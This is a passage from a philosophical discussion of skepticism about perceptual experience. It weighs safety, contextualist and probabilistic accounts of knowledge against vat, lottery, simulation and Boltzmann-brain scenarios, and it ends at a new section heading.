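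An ordinary agent can safely believe that her experience is veridical. If there is no red lamp near her kitchen, she isn't drugged, and nobody puts brains in vats, then her experience is veridical in every close world where she has it and trusts it. When she forms the belief simply by trusting the experience, safety is the schema with worlds ranked by distance. She can meet the safety condition because its threshold does not depend on how far away the nearest error is.

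The condition is not too easy to meet. If her housemate is the photographer, for example, her belief is unsafe, because she could easily have been looking at a white cup. In a similar case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally walks into a showroom and sees red shoes under red lights. She doesn't know that they are red if there is a close world in which the owner put white ones there instead. That world counts as close even though its history diverged from the actual one before Sally came in. If close worlds had to share the whole actual past, the shoes would be red in all of them, and Sally's belief would be safe no matter how the owner chose his stock.

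Safety also preserves closure. If there is no close world in which the agent has her experience and the cup isn't red, there is none in which she has it and the cup is white under a red lamp. Likewise, if the zoo visitor's belief that the animal is a zebra is safe, so is the belief, deduced from it, that the animal isn't a disguised mule. Closure also holds for deductions from two premises, provided that the way the agent reaches the conclusion includes the ways she reached both premises. If both premises are true in every close world, so is their joint consequence. Pritchard's version is a little weaker here, since each premise may be false in a few nearby worlds, and over a long deduction those few could become many.

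### The kitchen and the vat

We can compare the agent in her kitchen with a twin who has always been a brain in a vat. The two have exactly the same experiences, memories and thoughts. Each seems to see a red cup and believes that her experience is veridical. As before, the distances below are invented and the threshold is 3.

| Scenario with this experience | Is the experience veridical? | Distance from the kitchen | Distance from the vat |
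|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning, red cup | Yes | 0 | 9 |
| White cup under a red lamp | No | 4 | 9 |
| Lifelong vat | No | 9 | 0 |
| Lifelong vat with a newer machine | No | 9 | 1 |

Measured from the kitchen, only the ordinary morning is within the threshold, so the agent's belief is safe. Measured from the vat, only the two vat scenarios are within it, and the twin is wrong in both. Kitchens with cups in them are as remote for the twin as vats are for the agent, so the twin would be mistaken if she dismissed vats as too far-fetched to worry about. Both rankings come from the same rule applied from different starting points, and neither the agent nor the twin can tell by reflection which starting point is hers.

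The agent in the kitchen therefore has grounds for the ranking, meaning facts that make it correct, while the twin has none, even though their inner lives are the same. A skeptic who says that the agent's situation is close to the vat scenario is making a claim about the world without giving evidence for it.

### Stroud's complaint

Barry Stroud thinks that an answer of this kind leaves us dissatisfied even if it is true. In *Understanding Human Knowledge in General* (1989), which G. J. Mattey discusses in his lecture notes on skepticism, Stroud imagines an externalist version of Descartes. The real Descartes tried to prove that a non-deceiving God exists, so that he could trust whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly. The familiar objection is that he had to trust such perceptions to give the proof. The externalist Descartes escapes this circle because he has knowledge as long as God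 exists and guarantees his clear and distinct perceptions, whether or not he ever finds out about the guarantee. But he can say only that *if* his story about God is true, then he knows things. According to Stroud, he should admit, "I wonder whether I understand human knowledge or not."

The same goes for an agent who appeals to close worlds. Echeverri (2022), in *Epistemological Disjunctivism and the Conditionality Problem for Externalism*, lays out the reasoning she would need in order to claim knowledge for herself. Applied to her experience and to safety, it runs as follows:

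1. I believe that my experience is veridical.
2. If that belief is safe (and meets any other conditions), then I know that my experience is veridical.
3. The belief is safe and meets those conditions.

Her argument concludes that she knows her experience is veridical, and her twin can recite the same three steps. The theory of knowledge gives her only step 2. To reach the conclusion, she also needs step 3, which depends on facts about her surroundings that she can't discover by reflection.

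An externalist can reply that she can know her experience is veridical without step 3. She needs step 3 only to know that she knows, and people often know things without knowing that they do. Mattey mentions Colin Radford's example of someone who recalls the right answer to a question but can't say whether he is remembering it or guessing. The externalist can add that she may well know step 3. She has learned that nobody can keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it a lifetime of experience, and if she could not easily have been wrong about that, she knows it too. Stroud answers that this just moves the problem up a level, since she can now say only that if *that* belief is safe, she knows it.

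He is right that the externalist never arrives at an assurance that the twin could not also produce. But it is hard to see what would count as one. Nozick points out that if someone offered an argument to show that the tank is impossible, the operators could feed the same argument to the man inside, together with the feeling that it was convincing. As long as the twin shares everything the agent has to go on, she shares every argument as well. Echeverri observes that any theory of knowledge has the conditional form of step 2, so the complaint is not only about externalism. (Disjunctivists try to meet it by denying that the twin has the same reasons, but Echeverri argues that they face it too.)

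The complaint therefore shows that distance gives the agent facts without the reasons she may well want, but it doesn't show that she fails to know. *Ignorance and knowledge* concludes that an externalist can save knowledge from the skeptic in this way only by giving up *rationally grounded* knowledge, and that this is too much to give up.

### Which worlds count

Baumann argues that a person can know something without believing it safely. In his example, two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, work in the same town, and each wears a perfect mask of the other's face. Frank sees Gottit leaving the bank and takes him for Nogood. Then Gottit's mask slips, for the only time ever, and Frank sees the face underneath and concludes that the robber is Gottit. Baumann thinks Frank obviously knows this. But Frank could easily have run into Nogood wearing his Gottit mask, and would then have falsely believed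 that he was looking at Gottit.

A defender of safety might say that Frank doesn't know after all, because the face could have been a second mask. Baumann answers that Frank has no reason for such a doubt, and he is willing to adjust the story to exclude it, for example by making the town too hot for anyone to wear two masks. If the mere possibility of doubt destroyed knowledge, nobody could know that an apple was an apple, since it might be a strange animal that looks like one.

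The more promising defense is that Frank forms his belief by seeing a mask slip off Gottit's face, and that there is no close world in which he sees a mask slip off anyone else's. Baumann grants that seeing the mask slip may improve Frank's reasons, but he says that Frank would also have good reasons if he saw Nogood in the Gottit mask, and that nobody has explained why a modest difference in reasons should make a world less close. He supports this with a second story, *Fake Gottit*, in which all the robbers in the area wear Gottit masks except Gottit, who has left his Nogood mask at home. Frank sees Gottit's bare face, but Baumann says he does not know who it is, because he could easily have been looking at someone in a mask. The defender of safety therefore has to count the masked impostors in *Fake Gottit* but not in the original story.

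If the question is whether an experience is veridical, there is a principled way to choose which scenarios to compare, which is to include only those in which the agent has the same experience. In the original story, Frank has an experience as of a mask slipping from Gottit's face. He would not have had it in front of Nogood in a Gottit mask, so that situation is not a skeptical scenario for his experience. In *Fake Gottit*, he could have had the same experience in front of an impostor. The schema therefore gives the same verdicts as Baumann on both stories. His counterexample succeeds only if we describe Frank's way of forming the belief more broadly, for instance as going by the look of the robber's face.

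A general difficulty for safety is how broadly to describe the method used to form a belief. A very broad description makes safety too hard to achieve. Williamson considers someone who looks at a pencil on a desk and then walks slowly backward until it is a blur. If looking from across the room counts as the same method as looking from close up, the errors she would make at a distance imply that she didn't know about the pencil when it was in front of her.

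Describing an agent's method very narrowly can make safety too easy to achieve. According to Pritchard, someone who sees her hands forms her belief by perception and a brain in a vat does not, so the vat would be irrelevant even if it were close. Williamson reaches a similar result by treating a person's evidence as everything she knows, which gives the agent better evidence than her twin. Even if these arguments work against the vat, they count too many beliefs as safe when the belief is that an experience is veridical. If the agent's method is *seeing the cup as it really is*, then nobody who uses it is ever wrong, and her belief is safe even when the photographer's lamp is on most mornings. Baumann makes the same objection to any account of reasons or methods that counts the masked-Nogood worlds as distant because Frank would be wrong in them.

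We can avoid both extremes by letting the experience fix the method, as the schema does, but a belief can then pass the test without being knowledge. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide which of two sums to believe, and becomes convinced that 42 × 17 = 714. That is true in every possible world, so her conviction has no skeptical scenarios and passes the test. But she doesn't know it, because if the coin had landed the other way she would have been just as convinced that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. Williamson and Pritchard handle such cases by also counting false beliefs in *other* propositions that she could easily have formed in the same way. That seems right, but it brings back the problem of saying what "the same way" means.

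Baumann's deeper objection is that every ranking of worlds by closeness involves arbitrary choices. He thinks that two people could disagree, without either being mistaken, about whether a world is close if the robbers forget their masks or the light is too bad for Frank to see, but that they couldn't disagree in this way about whether Frank knows. Williamson concedes part of the point. He says that which cases count as similar depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows, and that safety is meant to illuminate the structure of knowledge, not to provide a recipe for deciding whether someone knows.

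The vat is remote from an ordinary kitchen by almost any reasonable standard of similarity. The choice of standard matters more for local scenarios. If the photographer sold his red lamp last month, or keeps it in the flat next door, it is unclear whether the agent could easily have been looking at a white cup. Some philosophers respond by ranking scenarios by how normal they are instead. A skeptic may also ask why resemblance in the chosen respects should settle what the agent knows. Williamson's answer refers back to knowledge, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the agent has any.

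### Letting the conversation decide

Contextualists accept that there is no single answer to how close a world has to be, because they think the standard for applying the word "knows" varies with the conversation. A man who is six feet tall counts as tall in most conversations but not when a basketball coach is picking a team. Similarly, on the contextualist view, the same agent may count as knowing in one conversation and not in another, though nothing about her has changed.

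Keith DeRose states his version in terms of distance. According to Neta's *S Knows That P*, DeRose holds that context determines how stringent the standards of reliability are, so in a relaxed context a person can know something even though her method would not track the truth in every possible world. When someone says that the agent knows (or doesn't know) that she is not in a vat, the standard tends to rise until it includes the nearest worlds in which she is in one. By that standard she knows neither that she isn't in a vat nor that the cup is red, though by the everyday standard she knows both. DeRose thus keeps what is attractive about sensitivity without giving up closure, because at any one standard she knows both things or neither.

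Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, starts from the idea that knowledge is infallible, so nobody can know p while possibilities of error remain. But someone who says "every glass is empty" is ignoring most of the glasses in the world, and Lewis treats "every possibility" in the same way. On his definition, a person knows p if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, *except for those that we are properly ignoring*, where "we" are the people talking about her. Her evidence eliminates a possibility only if she would have a different experience or memory in it, so it never eliminates a skeptical scenario. Piazza and Dolcini (2020) make explicit in *Possibilities Regained* that, strictly, this defines when the words "knows that p" are true of someone in a given conversation.

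For Lewis, the relevant alternatives are the possibilities that we may not properly ignore, so he needs to explain which those are. Nozick's conditional suggests that an alternative to p is relevant if it would or might be true if p were false. Safety suggests that an alternative is relevant if it might be true in the person's actual circumstances. Lewis instead gives a list of rules, three of which are prohibitions. By the Rule of Actuality, we may never ignore the situation that the person is really in. This is why the twin in the vat does not know that her experience is veridical, however relaxed the conversation. By the Rule of Belief, we may not ignore a possibility that the person believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree, and the threshold is lower when a mistake would be disastrous. By the Rule of Resemblance, we may not ignore a possibility that saliently resembles another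 we may not ignore. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock does not know the time, because her situation closely resembles one in which she looked at it a few minutes earlier.

Other rules permit us to ignore possibilities, though exceptions can override them. We may assume that perception, memory and testimony are working properly in the case at hand, that a sample is representative, and that the best explanation of our evidence is true. We may also ignore what the people around us normally ignore. In an ordinary kitchen, these rules let us ignore the red lamp and the vat. But if most people in the agent's world hallucinated, and she had only narrowly escaped doing so, the Rules of Actuality and Resemblance would together forbid us to ignore the possibility that she was hallucinating.

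Skeptical scenarios pose a difficulty for Lewis's Rule of Resemblance, because the agent has exactly the same evidence in them as in her actual situation. If that resemblance counted, we could never properly ignore the possibility that she is a brain in a vat, and Lewis would have to concede to the skeptic. He therefore makes an exception for it. He admits that the exception seems ad hoc, and says he doesn't know how to restate the rule without it. He stipulates the exception where a skeptic would most want an argument, though the stipulation is sensible given what we use the word "know" for.

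Under the last rule, the Rule of Attention, we cannot properly ignore a possibility while we are attending to it. Lewis uses this rule to explain the skeptic's power. Once someone mentions the vat, that possibility becomes relevant and stays relevant until the conversation moves on. Closure holds within each context. It seems to fail only because we accept in one context that the agent knows about the cup, and then change the context by mentioning vats.

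The rule makes it hard for an agent to know that her experience is veridical. She can know that the cup is red while thinking only about breakfast. But to ask whether her experience is veridical, she has to consider the possibility that it isn't, which makes that possibility relevant. Unless her evidence eliminates it, she can't truly say that she knows. Lewis accepts that some knowledge is "elusive", meaning that a person loses it by trying to claim it. He suggests that two philosophers walking in the bush can discuss deceiving demons and still know which way they are going, because the part of each mind that handles navigation isn't involved in the argument. This doesn't help the agent, because the argument is about the very thing she wants to know.

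*Ignorance and knowledge* objects that contextualism capitulates to the skeptic, who wins every conversation he joins. Lewis anticipates an opponent who thinks we may go on dismissing far-fetched possibilities even while we attend to them, and who would rewrite the definition of knowledge to exclude the possibilities we *could* properly have ignored. Lewis calls the result a standoff. He wanted to explain why the skeptic's argument seems irresistible, and someone who finds it easy to resist doesn't need the explanation. That is a fair reply, but in making it Lewis concedes that the Rule of Attention rests on how skeptical arguments strike people. An agent who wants to know whether a lamp is shining on her cup has reason to prefer the rewritten definition, because her answer then doesn't depend on whether anyone has just mentioned lamps.

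Jonathan Schaffer raised another objection, which Schwarz recounts on his blog. A professor shows a student a goldfinch and asks whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. Goldfinches have black wings and canaries have yellow ones. The student sees that the wings are black but doesn't realize what this indicates, so he answers that he doesn't know. He seems to be right. Yet his evidence appears to eliminate every relevant alternative, since an ordinary canary would have looked different to him. The only possibilities left are far-fetched ones that we normally ignore, in which something else looks exactly like a goldfinch. So Lewis's definition seems to imply that the student knows.

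Lewis can use the Rule of Belief to agree that the student doesn't know. As far as the student has worked out, canaries may have black wings, so he gives a substantial degree of belief to the possibility that this bird is a black-winged canary. His experience doesn't eliminate that possibility, and the rule forbids us to ignore it. This reply is less convincing if the student once learned that canaries have yellow wings but fails to make the connection. Lewis could say that this student's mind is divided, with the fact about canaries in one compartment and the sight of the bird in another, so that neither compartment contains the knowledge. Or he could say that the student knows without believing, as he says of a timid pupil who has the right answer but no confidence in it. But unlike the timid pupil, the student with the goldfinch hasn't arrived at the answer.

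The agent in the kitchen can also miss a clue. Suppose the wall behind the cup looks white, which it would not if a red lamp were lighting the room. Her experience then eliminates the most likely way the cup's color could mislead her. But if she has never thought about how colored light behaves, she may look straight at the wall and still have no idea whether a red lamp is on.

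## Remoteness as low probability

One proposal is that a scenario is remote if it is improbable given all of the agent's evidence. This is probably what most people mean when they call a scenario far-fetched. The agent can, at least in principle, work out this probability by reflection alone, whereas a scenario's closeness to the actual world depends on facts she may be unable to detect.

If evidence consists of experiences and memories, the vat scenario is equally improbable for the agent in the kitchen and her twin in the vat. The twin is reasonable to dismiss it, though she is mistaken. When remoteness is ranked by probability, truth therefore has to be a separate requirement for knowledge.

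The schema should also use the total probability of the skeptical scenarios. Any single scenario is extremely improbable when described in full detail, even an ordinary morning described down to the position of each crumb on the table. If we ranked scenarios individually, those in which the agent's state is veridical would be as remote as the skeptical ones. On the adjusted schema, the agent knows that her state is veridical only if the total probability of its skeptical scenarios, given that she is in the state, is below some small threshold.

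### What the experience cannot do

In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) argues that the agent's experience of a red cup can't make the skeptical scenarios less probable. His target is dogmatism, the view that an experience can justify a belief without any independent justification for rejecting skeptical scenarios.

Let H be the hypothesis that a white cup is standing under a red lamp and looks red to the agent. Let E be the claim that she seems to see a red cup. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of H once she has the experience:

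> P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of H, meaning its probability before she takes the experience into account. P(E | H) is the probability of the experience if H is true. Since H entails that she has the experience, P(E | H) is 1, and the formula reduces to P(H) / P(E). P(E) is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make H less probable, and makes H more probable unless the experience was already certain.

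Suppose that H, the lamp hypothesis, has a prior probability of 0.001, and that if H is false, the agent has a 0.01 probability of seeming to see a red cup, because she owns many cups of other colors and often leaves the table bare. P(E) is then 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.01, or 0.01099. The posterior probability of H is 0.001 / 0.01099, or about 0.09, which is about 91 times its prior probability.

Suppose for simplicity that the only other way she could have this experience is to look at a red cup in ordinary light.

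| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the experience | Probability after the experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup in ordinary light | 0.00999 | 1 | 0.909 |
| White cup under a red lamp | 0.001 | 1 | 0.091 |
| Anything else | 0.98901 | 0 | 0 |

The experience rules out the blue cups and the bare tables, and their probability goes to the two remaining hypotheses. A red cup is now very probable, so the experience is excellent evidence for one. But it doesn't favor the red cup over the white cup under the lamp. The red cup is still about ten times as probable as the white one, just as it was before she looked.

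Other philosophers give the same result with different examples. McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, discusses a table that looks red but might be white with red lights shining on it. Schwarz imagines evidence that raises the probability of a zebra from about 0.3 to about 0.9, and points out that it also raises the probability of a disguised mule. Smith, in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, states the general rule: given a few assumptions, learning one part of a conjunction makes the whole conjunction more probable. "I seem to see a red cup, and my experience is not veridical" is a conjunction, and when the agent has the experience, she learns its first half. So having an experience always makes it more probable that she is having that experience and it is misleading. (Smith notes that the rule fails in a theory of probability built on intuitionistic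 logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.)

White concludes that an experience justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for denying the skeptical alternatives. This is because H must be false if the cup is red and the light is ordinary, so the probability of a red cup in ordinary light can never exceed the probability that H is false. The experience lowers the probability that H is false from 0.999 to 0.909. To end up confident that she is seeing a red cup in ordinary light, the agent must start out at least as confident that there is no white cup under a red lamp.

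She can gather further evidence against the lamp hypothesis. Suppose she carries the cup to the window, where a white cup would have only a 0.01 probability of still looking red. If the cup still looks red, the probability of the lamp hypothesis falls from 0.091 back to about 0.001. But no such check would provide evidence against a vat hypothesis that specifies all of her experiences.

A vaguer vat hypothesis, on which the agent is a brain in a vat having some experiences or other, does not entail that she will seem to see a cup. If most vats would produce only noise, her orderly experiences are evidence against this hypothesis. But she needs a reason to think that most vats would produce noise, and she can't get one by observing vats unless she already trusts her experiences. How far she may discount the hypothesis therefore depends on probabilities she did not get from her experiences.

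### Where the low priors come from

If remoteness means low probability, the vat scenario is remote only if the priors already make it improbable. Some philosophers try to justify such priors by arguing that ordinary hypotheses explain experience better than skeptical ones.

Others treat the low priors as a basic requirement of rationality. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz imagines a world that is just like ours until today but in which everything turns into plum jam tomorrow. All our evidence fits that world, and on any way of counting possibilities, at least as many worlds break their past patterns as continue them. Yet nobody should take the plum jam seriously, so Schwarz infers that pattern-breaking worlds must have much lower prior probabilities than the others. He says the same of a scenario in which he has all his present experiences, as of typing in a café, but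 is really Napoleon directing troops on a battlefield.

Schwarz admits that this begs the question against someone who believes in such a scenario, and he thinks we shouldn't engage with a skeptic on the skeptic's own terms. The plum jam example is persuasive, because anyone who gave all possible futures equal probability could not learn anything from the past. But it is an argument that we must favor some scenarios over others to learn at all, and a skeptic can accept this while doubting that we do learn.

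### The lottery

Even if the agent has suitable priors and the skeptical scenarios for her experience have a total probability of one in a million, that may not be enough for her to know that the experience is veridical.

Imagine she holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. The organizers have made the draw but not announced the result. The probability that her ticket lost is 0.999999, but most people would say that she doesn't know it lost. A larger lottery would not change this. Requiring that her belief also be true doesn't help. The 999,999 people whose tickets lost would then count as knowing that they lost, and only the winner would not, when it seems that none of them knew.

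People also seem to know things that are less probable. Someone who reads in a newspaper that ticket 402,113 won can know that it did, even if newspapers misprint winning numbers more than once in a million times.

Dogramaci (2013), in *A problem for rationalist responses to skepticism*, uses the lottery to argue that *statistical inference*, or inferring that something is G just because it is an F and most Fs are Gs, does not give knowledge. Gilbert Harman wondered whether we refuse to say that ticket holders know they will lose because we want to win the money. Dogramaci replies with cases much like Smith's die, where nobody has a prize in mind. For example, if someone deals us a poker hand face down, we don't know that it isn't a straight flush.

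Dogramaci finds some other cases trickier. Jonathan Vogel described a tournament on a very hard golf course. We are inclined to say we know that the players will not *all* score a hole-in-one on it, though we seem to have only statistics to go on. Dogramaci follows John Hawthorne in replying that this inclination fades once we remember that, if people held enough such tournaments, all the players in one of them would eventually score a hole-in-one. But the same reasoning may also count against ordinary knowledge. If enough people looked at enough cups, some of them would eventually be fooled by an unnoticed lamp, and we don't usually conclude that nobody knows what color a cup is.

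Dogramaci also denies that his view makes ordinary inductive knowledge impossible. He says that when the fuel gauge points to E, the driver knows the tank is empty because an empty tank best explains the reading, not merely because most such readings are correct.

If the lottery ticket holder cannot properly set aside the possibility that she has won, then the agent cannot properly set aside the possibility that she is looking at a white cup merely because it is improbable. A low probability of error may still be necessary for knowledge, so the lottery does not show that an agent could know her experience is veridical even if the skeptical scenarios were probable.

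### One misleading experience

Dogramaci mainly argues against what he calls Rationalism, the view that a person must know that skeptical scenarios are false independently of what she knows by perception. Many Rationalists say that we are entitled by default to trust that our senses are generally reliable. This would rule out the dream, demon and vat scenarios, since a person's senses are not reliable in any of them.

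However, a person with excellent senses can have a single misleading experience, perhaps because of a hologram, a brief fault in her brain or a demon who intervenes only once. Dogramaci calls these *one-off* scenarios. In the most general one, which he calls *error*, things appear a certain way to her but are not that way, for whatever reason. Cross would say that this scenario doesn't disturb anyone because it lacks a back story. Dogramaci answers that he is asking what our knowledge depends on, and that a back story makes no difference to that.

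To deny *error* is to say that if things appear this way, they are this way. An agent who knows that she is having the experience and that *error* is false can conclude that the experience is veridical. So Dogramaci is asking how she could know that her experience is veridical without relying on what she sees.

He considers three answers. She might know by default, without inference, that this particular experience is veridical. But trusting one's senses in general does not amount to having default knowledge, for every experience one will ever have, that it is correct. She might deduce it from the premise that her senses are *never* wrong, but that premise is false. Or she might infer it from the premise that they are *usually* right. Then she is reasoning like the ticket holder, because a one-off scenario is the possibility that this experience is one of the rare exceptions.

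A Rationalist might reply that the agent needs only a *justified belief* that *error* is false before she looks, and that this belief becomes knowledge when she has the experience. Dogramaci objects that nothing explains the improvement. White's result strengthens Dogramaci's objection because the experience makes *error* more probable, so it would have to turn her belief into knowledge while lowering the belief's probability.

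Dogramaci himself thinks that the agent can know about the cup by perception and deduce that *error* is false. Rationalists think this reasoning is circular. Anyone, Rationalist or not, who says that the agent may discount a misleading experience *because* such experiences are rare has to explain how she differs from the ticket holder. It might help if she had evidence about this particular experience, such as that the wall behind the cup looks white. That is more than a statistic about her senses, though she relies on her eyes to get it.

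### How much probability is at stake

Schwitzgebel (2015) argues in *1% Skepticism* that radical skeptical scenarios, in which a large share of a person's ordinary beliefs are badly wrong, have a probability much higher than one in a million. He suggests giving them a combined probability of between 0.1% and 1%, and he would accept a figure ten times higher or lower.

He reaches this figure by considering several kinds of scenario separately. He is confident that he is awake because his experience is detailed, stable and fits his memories, whereas he thinks dreams are sketchy. But some dream researchers hold that dreams can be just like waking life. He gives a 20% probability to being wrong about dreams in general and, if he is wrong, a 20% probability to often having ordinary office-like experiences in his sleep. Multiplying these gives a 4% probability that he often dreams experiences like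 his present one. He doesn't see how he could then be 99.999% sure that he is awake, and settles on about 99.9%. He gives about 0.1% to living in a small or short-lived computer simulation, another 0.1% to catastrophic possibilities in cosmology, and a little to scenarios he hasn't thought of. He sees no good reason to give even 0.0001% to the hypothesis that aliens put his brain in a vat last night.

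He does not lower these figures much in response to philosophical arguments against skepticism. He isn't certain of any anti-skeptical theory, such as that reliable processes make his beliefs justified or that rationality requires him to assume that he is awake. Such a theory may be true, but he can't use it to become certain that he is awake unless he is certain of the theory itself.

The exact numbers are hard to defend. Schwitzgebel gets his figure for dreaming by splitting the difference between a confidence that seems too low and one that seems too high, and he says the numbers only roughly indicate a degree of confidence. But even if his 1% is a hundred times too high, radical error is still a hundred times as probable as winning the million-ticket lottery. If knowledge required the skeptical scenarios to be less probable than a lottery win, the agent wouldn't know that her experience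 is veridical.

Schwitzgebel allows that he may know he is awake without being completely confident of it, but he is more interested in how a 1% skeptic should act. Once, while walking across an empty campus after reading about dreams, he put the probability that he was dreaming at 0.3% and leaped into the air to see if he could fly. By his calculation, the leap was worth trying because flying in a dream would have been delightful and failing while awake would do him almost no harm.

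Some philosophers give simulations a much higher probability than he does. Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches an advanced "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations will almost never simulate their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom sees no basis for strongly favoring one of these, and that David Chalmers puts the probability that we are in a simulation at roughly 25%. Chalmers also argues that most ordinary beliefs could be true in a simulation, so some of that 25% may cover simulations that are not skeptical scenarios.

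Schwarz thinks the probability that we are in a simulation is negligible. He gives simulations a low prior, either because experience in them would be deceptive or because they add a hidden layer of reality that we have no reason to believe in. He also thinks most programs that could generate experiences would produce poorer and more chaotic ones than his. One objection is that the people running a simulation would want it to be coherent. Schwarz replies that, before any evidence, we are not entitled to assume that such people exist or to assume anything about what they want.

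But the low prior probability of skeptical scenarios does not protect ordinary beliefs against every kind of evidence. In *Evidentialism, conservatism, skepticism*, Schwarz imagines that in 2015 you learn that someone has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, nothing happens. If it landed tails, you will slowly become a brain in a vat by 2025 without noticing. In 2025 your experiences are ordinary, and you remember the coin. Schwarz says you should then be 50% confident that you are in a vat. The known chance seems to override the rule that skeptical scenarios deserve very little credence. He calls this "a strange and interesting fact, if true".

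Schwarz is less sure what to say if you had heard only a rumor of the plan. Suppose the rumor raises the probability that you will be in a vat by 2025 from about 10⁻²⁵ to 0.1. He doubts that in 2025 you may dismiss the rumor and trust your senses merely because the rumor has bad implications for your present situation.

These cases count in favor of ranking scenarios by probability. The ranking explains why you can properly discount the vat scenario when you are in an ordinary kitchen but not after the coin toss, even if the coin in fact landed heads. But if the scenario's low prior probability is only a starting point, we could in principle discover evidence that we are probably deceived.

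### When most observers are mistaken

Some physicists worry that cosmology has supplied such evidence. Particles moving at random will very occasionally form orderly arrangements. Given enough time, they will form a brain with the same experiences and apparent memories you have now, though it will almost always dissolve at once. Physicists call this a *Boltzmann brain*, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Surrounded by empty space, it might seem to see a red cup and to remember buying it.

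In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) estimates that Boltzmann brains form at a rate of roughly one in e^(10⁶⁶), which is so low that the choice of units makes no difference. A universe that lasted as long as ours has so far would almost certainly contain none, but in one that lasted e^(10¹²²) seconds, they would vastly outnumber ordinary observers, whose number Carroll puts at 10¹²⁴ at most. The leading model of cosmology arguably allows the universe to last that long, although Carroll describes several ways such a universe might not produce Boltzmann brains.

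If it does produce them, and we should give equal probability to being any of the observers who have exactly our experiences, then each of us is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

Seeing that we are not brains in empty space does not rule out that we are random fluctuations, because, as Carroll points out, random motion would also produce observers with arms, legs and telescopes. An astronomer cannot settle the question either by looking again at the radiation left over from the Big Bang. A random fluctuation should have vanished before the second look, but nearly all the observers who seem to remember finding the radiation both times are fluctuations too. As in White's result, evidence that the duplicates share cannot count against the hypothesis that she is one of them.

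Carroll himself replies that a theory on which most observers like us are random fluctuations is *cognitively unstable*, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If you are a fluctuation, your apparent knowledge of physics also came together by chance, and you have no reason to trust it. But that physics was your reason for thinking you are a fluctuation, so you can't both believe the theory and have good reason to believe it. Carroll recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. He grants that one of them could be true and that no evidence could count noticeably against it.

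This remedy is drastic, since it means rejecting a theory of the whole universe because of what the theory implies about us. Schwarz keeps the physics and rejects the assumption of equal probability instead. What we take ourselves to know about physics includes that we live on a planet, and a Boltzmann brain does not. So if that physics is true, we are not Boltzmann brains, whereas the assumption implies that we probably are. We therefore have to give up one or the other. On Schwarz's view, the universe may be full of Boltzmann brains, but each of us should still give a negligible probability to being one.

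In *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025) also argue that evidence for a vast number of duplicates is not evidence that you are one of them. In an earlier paper, Dogramaci objected to inferring that you are a Boltzmann brain from the premise that most observers like you are. He argued that you have further evidence that puts you in a narrower group, most of whose members are not Boltzmann brains. Carroll thinks it is cheating to favor ordinary observers on the basis of facts that they can't access. But Schwarz can answer that Carroll also relies on a prior that no evidence supports, and applies it to whole universes instead of to our place in one.

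Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, argue that the mistake is in how the argument uses evidence. The argument starts from the laws of physics and our present data. But a law relates what happens at one time to what happens at another, so we can't infer laws from present data unless we trust our records of the past. If we do trust them, we are not Boltzmann brains, since a Boltzmann brain's records are worthless. If we don't, we have no reason to believe the laws the argument depends on. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the argument to convicting a man based on one security video while ignoring a second that shows someone else firing the gun.

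They accept that their position is circular. We trust our records because of the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder increases over time, and we believe the second law because of our records. They see no harm in this as long as the resulting picture is coherent and makes good predictions. In *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (2025), a later paper with Jordan Scharnhorst, they warn that arguments both for and against Boltzmann brains can easily become circular without anyone noticing.

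These replies show that nobody can reasonably become confident, on the basis of physics, that she is a Boltzmann brain, but they leave open whether she should become less confident that she isn't one. Schwitzgebel imagines someone whose only evidence about the outside world comes from video feeds, and who sees evidence on them that the feeds are unreliable. She should become less sure of what the feeds show, rather than dismiss that evidence as self-defeating and go back to trusting them completely. Schwitzgebel agrees that it is probably unstable to be more than 50% confident of being a Boltzmann brain, but a small probability spread over many skeptical scenarios is not unstable in this way.

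### Predicting what happens next

In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) try to settle their dispute about Boltzmann brains. Müller defends a theory called Algorithmic Idealism, and McQueen, who believes in a fundamental physical world, criticizes it.

On Müller's theory, an observer is fundamentally a pattern of information, which he represents as a string of zeros and ones. The pattern is not located anywhere in a physical world. The simpler a continuation of the pattern is, meaning the shorter the computer program that could produce it, the more likely it is to come next. After a long string of ones, for example, another one is very likely. Müller shows that an observer governed by this rule will probably find that her experiences fit a simple world with stable laws.

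On this theory, you are a pattern that both a Boltzmann brain and an ordinary observer contain, so it makes no sense to ask which of them you are. You can ask only what you will experience next. Müller argues that, however many Boltzmann brains there are, you are far more likely to go on having ordinary experiences than to find everything around you dissolving.

McQueen objects that it isn't clear what the probabilities are probabilities of. If something moves from one pattern to the next, it resembles a soul and may leave empty patterns behind. If nothing does, there seems to be nobody for whom one of the continuations happens. McQueen also points out that a pattern includes information the observer is unaware of. An insect's nervous system may register the edge of a table before the insect notices that it is about to fall. Similarly, a Boltzmann brain might contain traces of the chaos around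 it, which would make its dissolution the likely continuation.

Müller replies that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. As for the traces, he argues that nearly all Boltzmann brains are almost completely uncorrelated with their surroundings, so nothing in them would make their dissolution predictable. The two agree that the theory still needs a clearer account of its probabilities, and of how an observer should make predictions when she can access only part of her own pattern.

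The agent in the kitchen asked whether her present experience is veridical, and Müller's rule doesn't answer that even if he is right. She may expect the cup to go on looking red, but that is a prediction about her next experience. Like Schwarz's rule, Müller's is a prior that favors simplicity, but Müller builds it into the laws of nature, while Schwarz treats his as a requirement of rationality.

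### Whether a skeptic can trust her own reasoning
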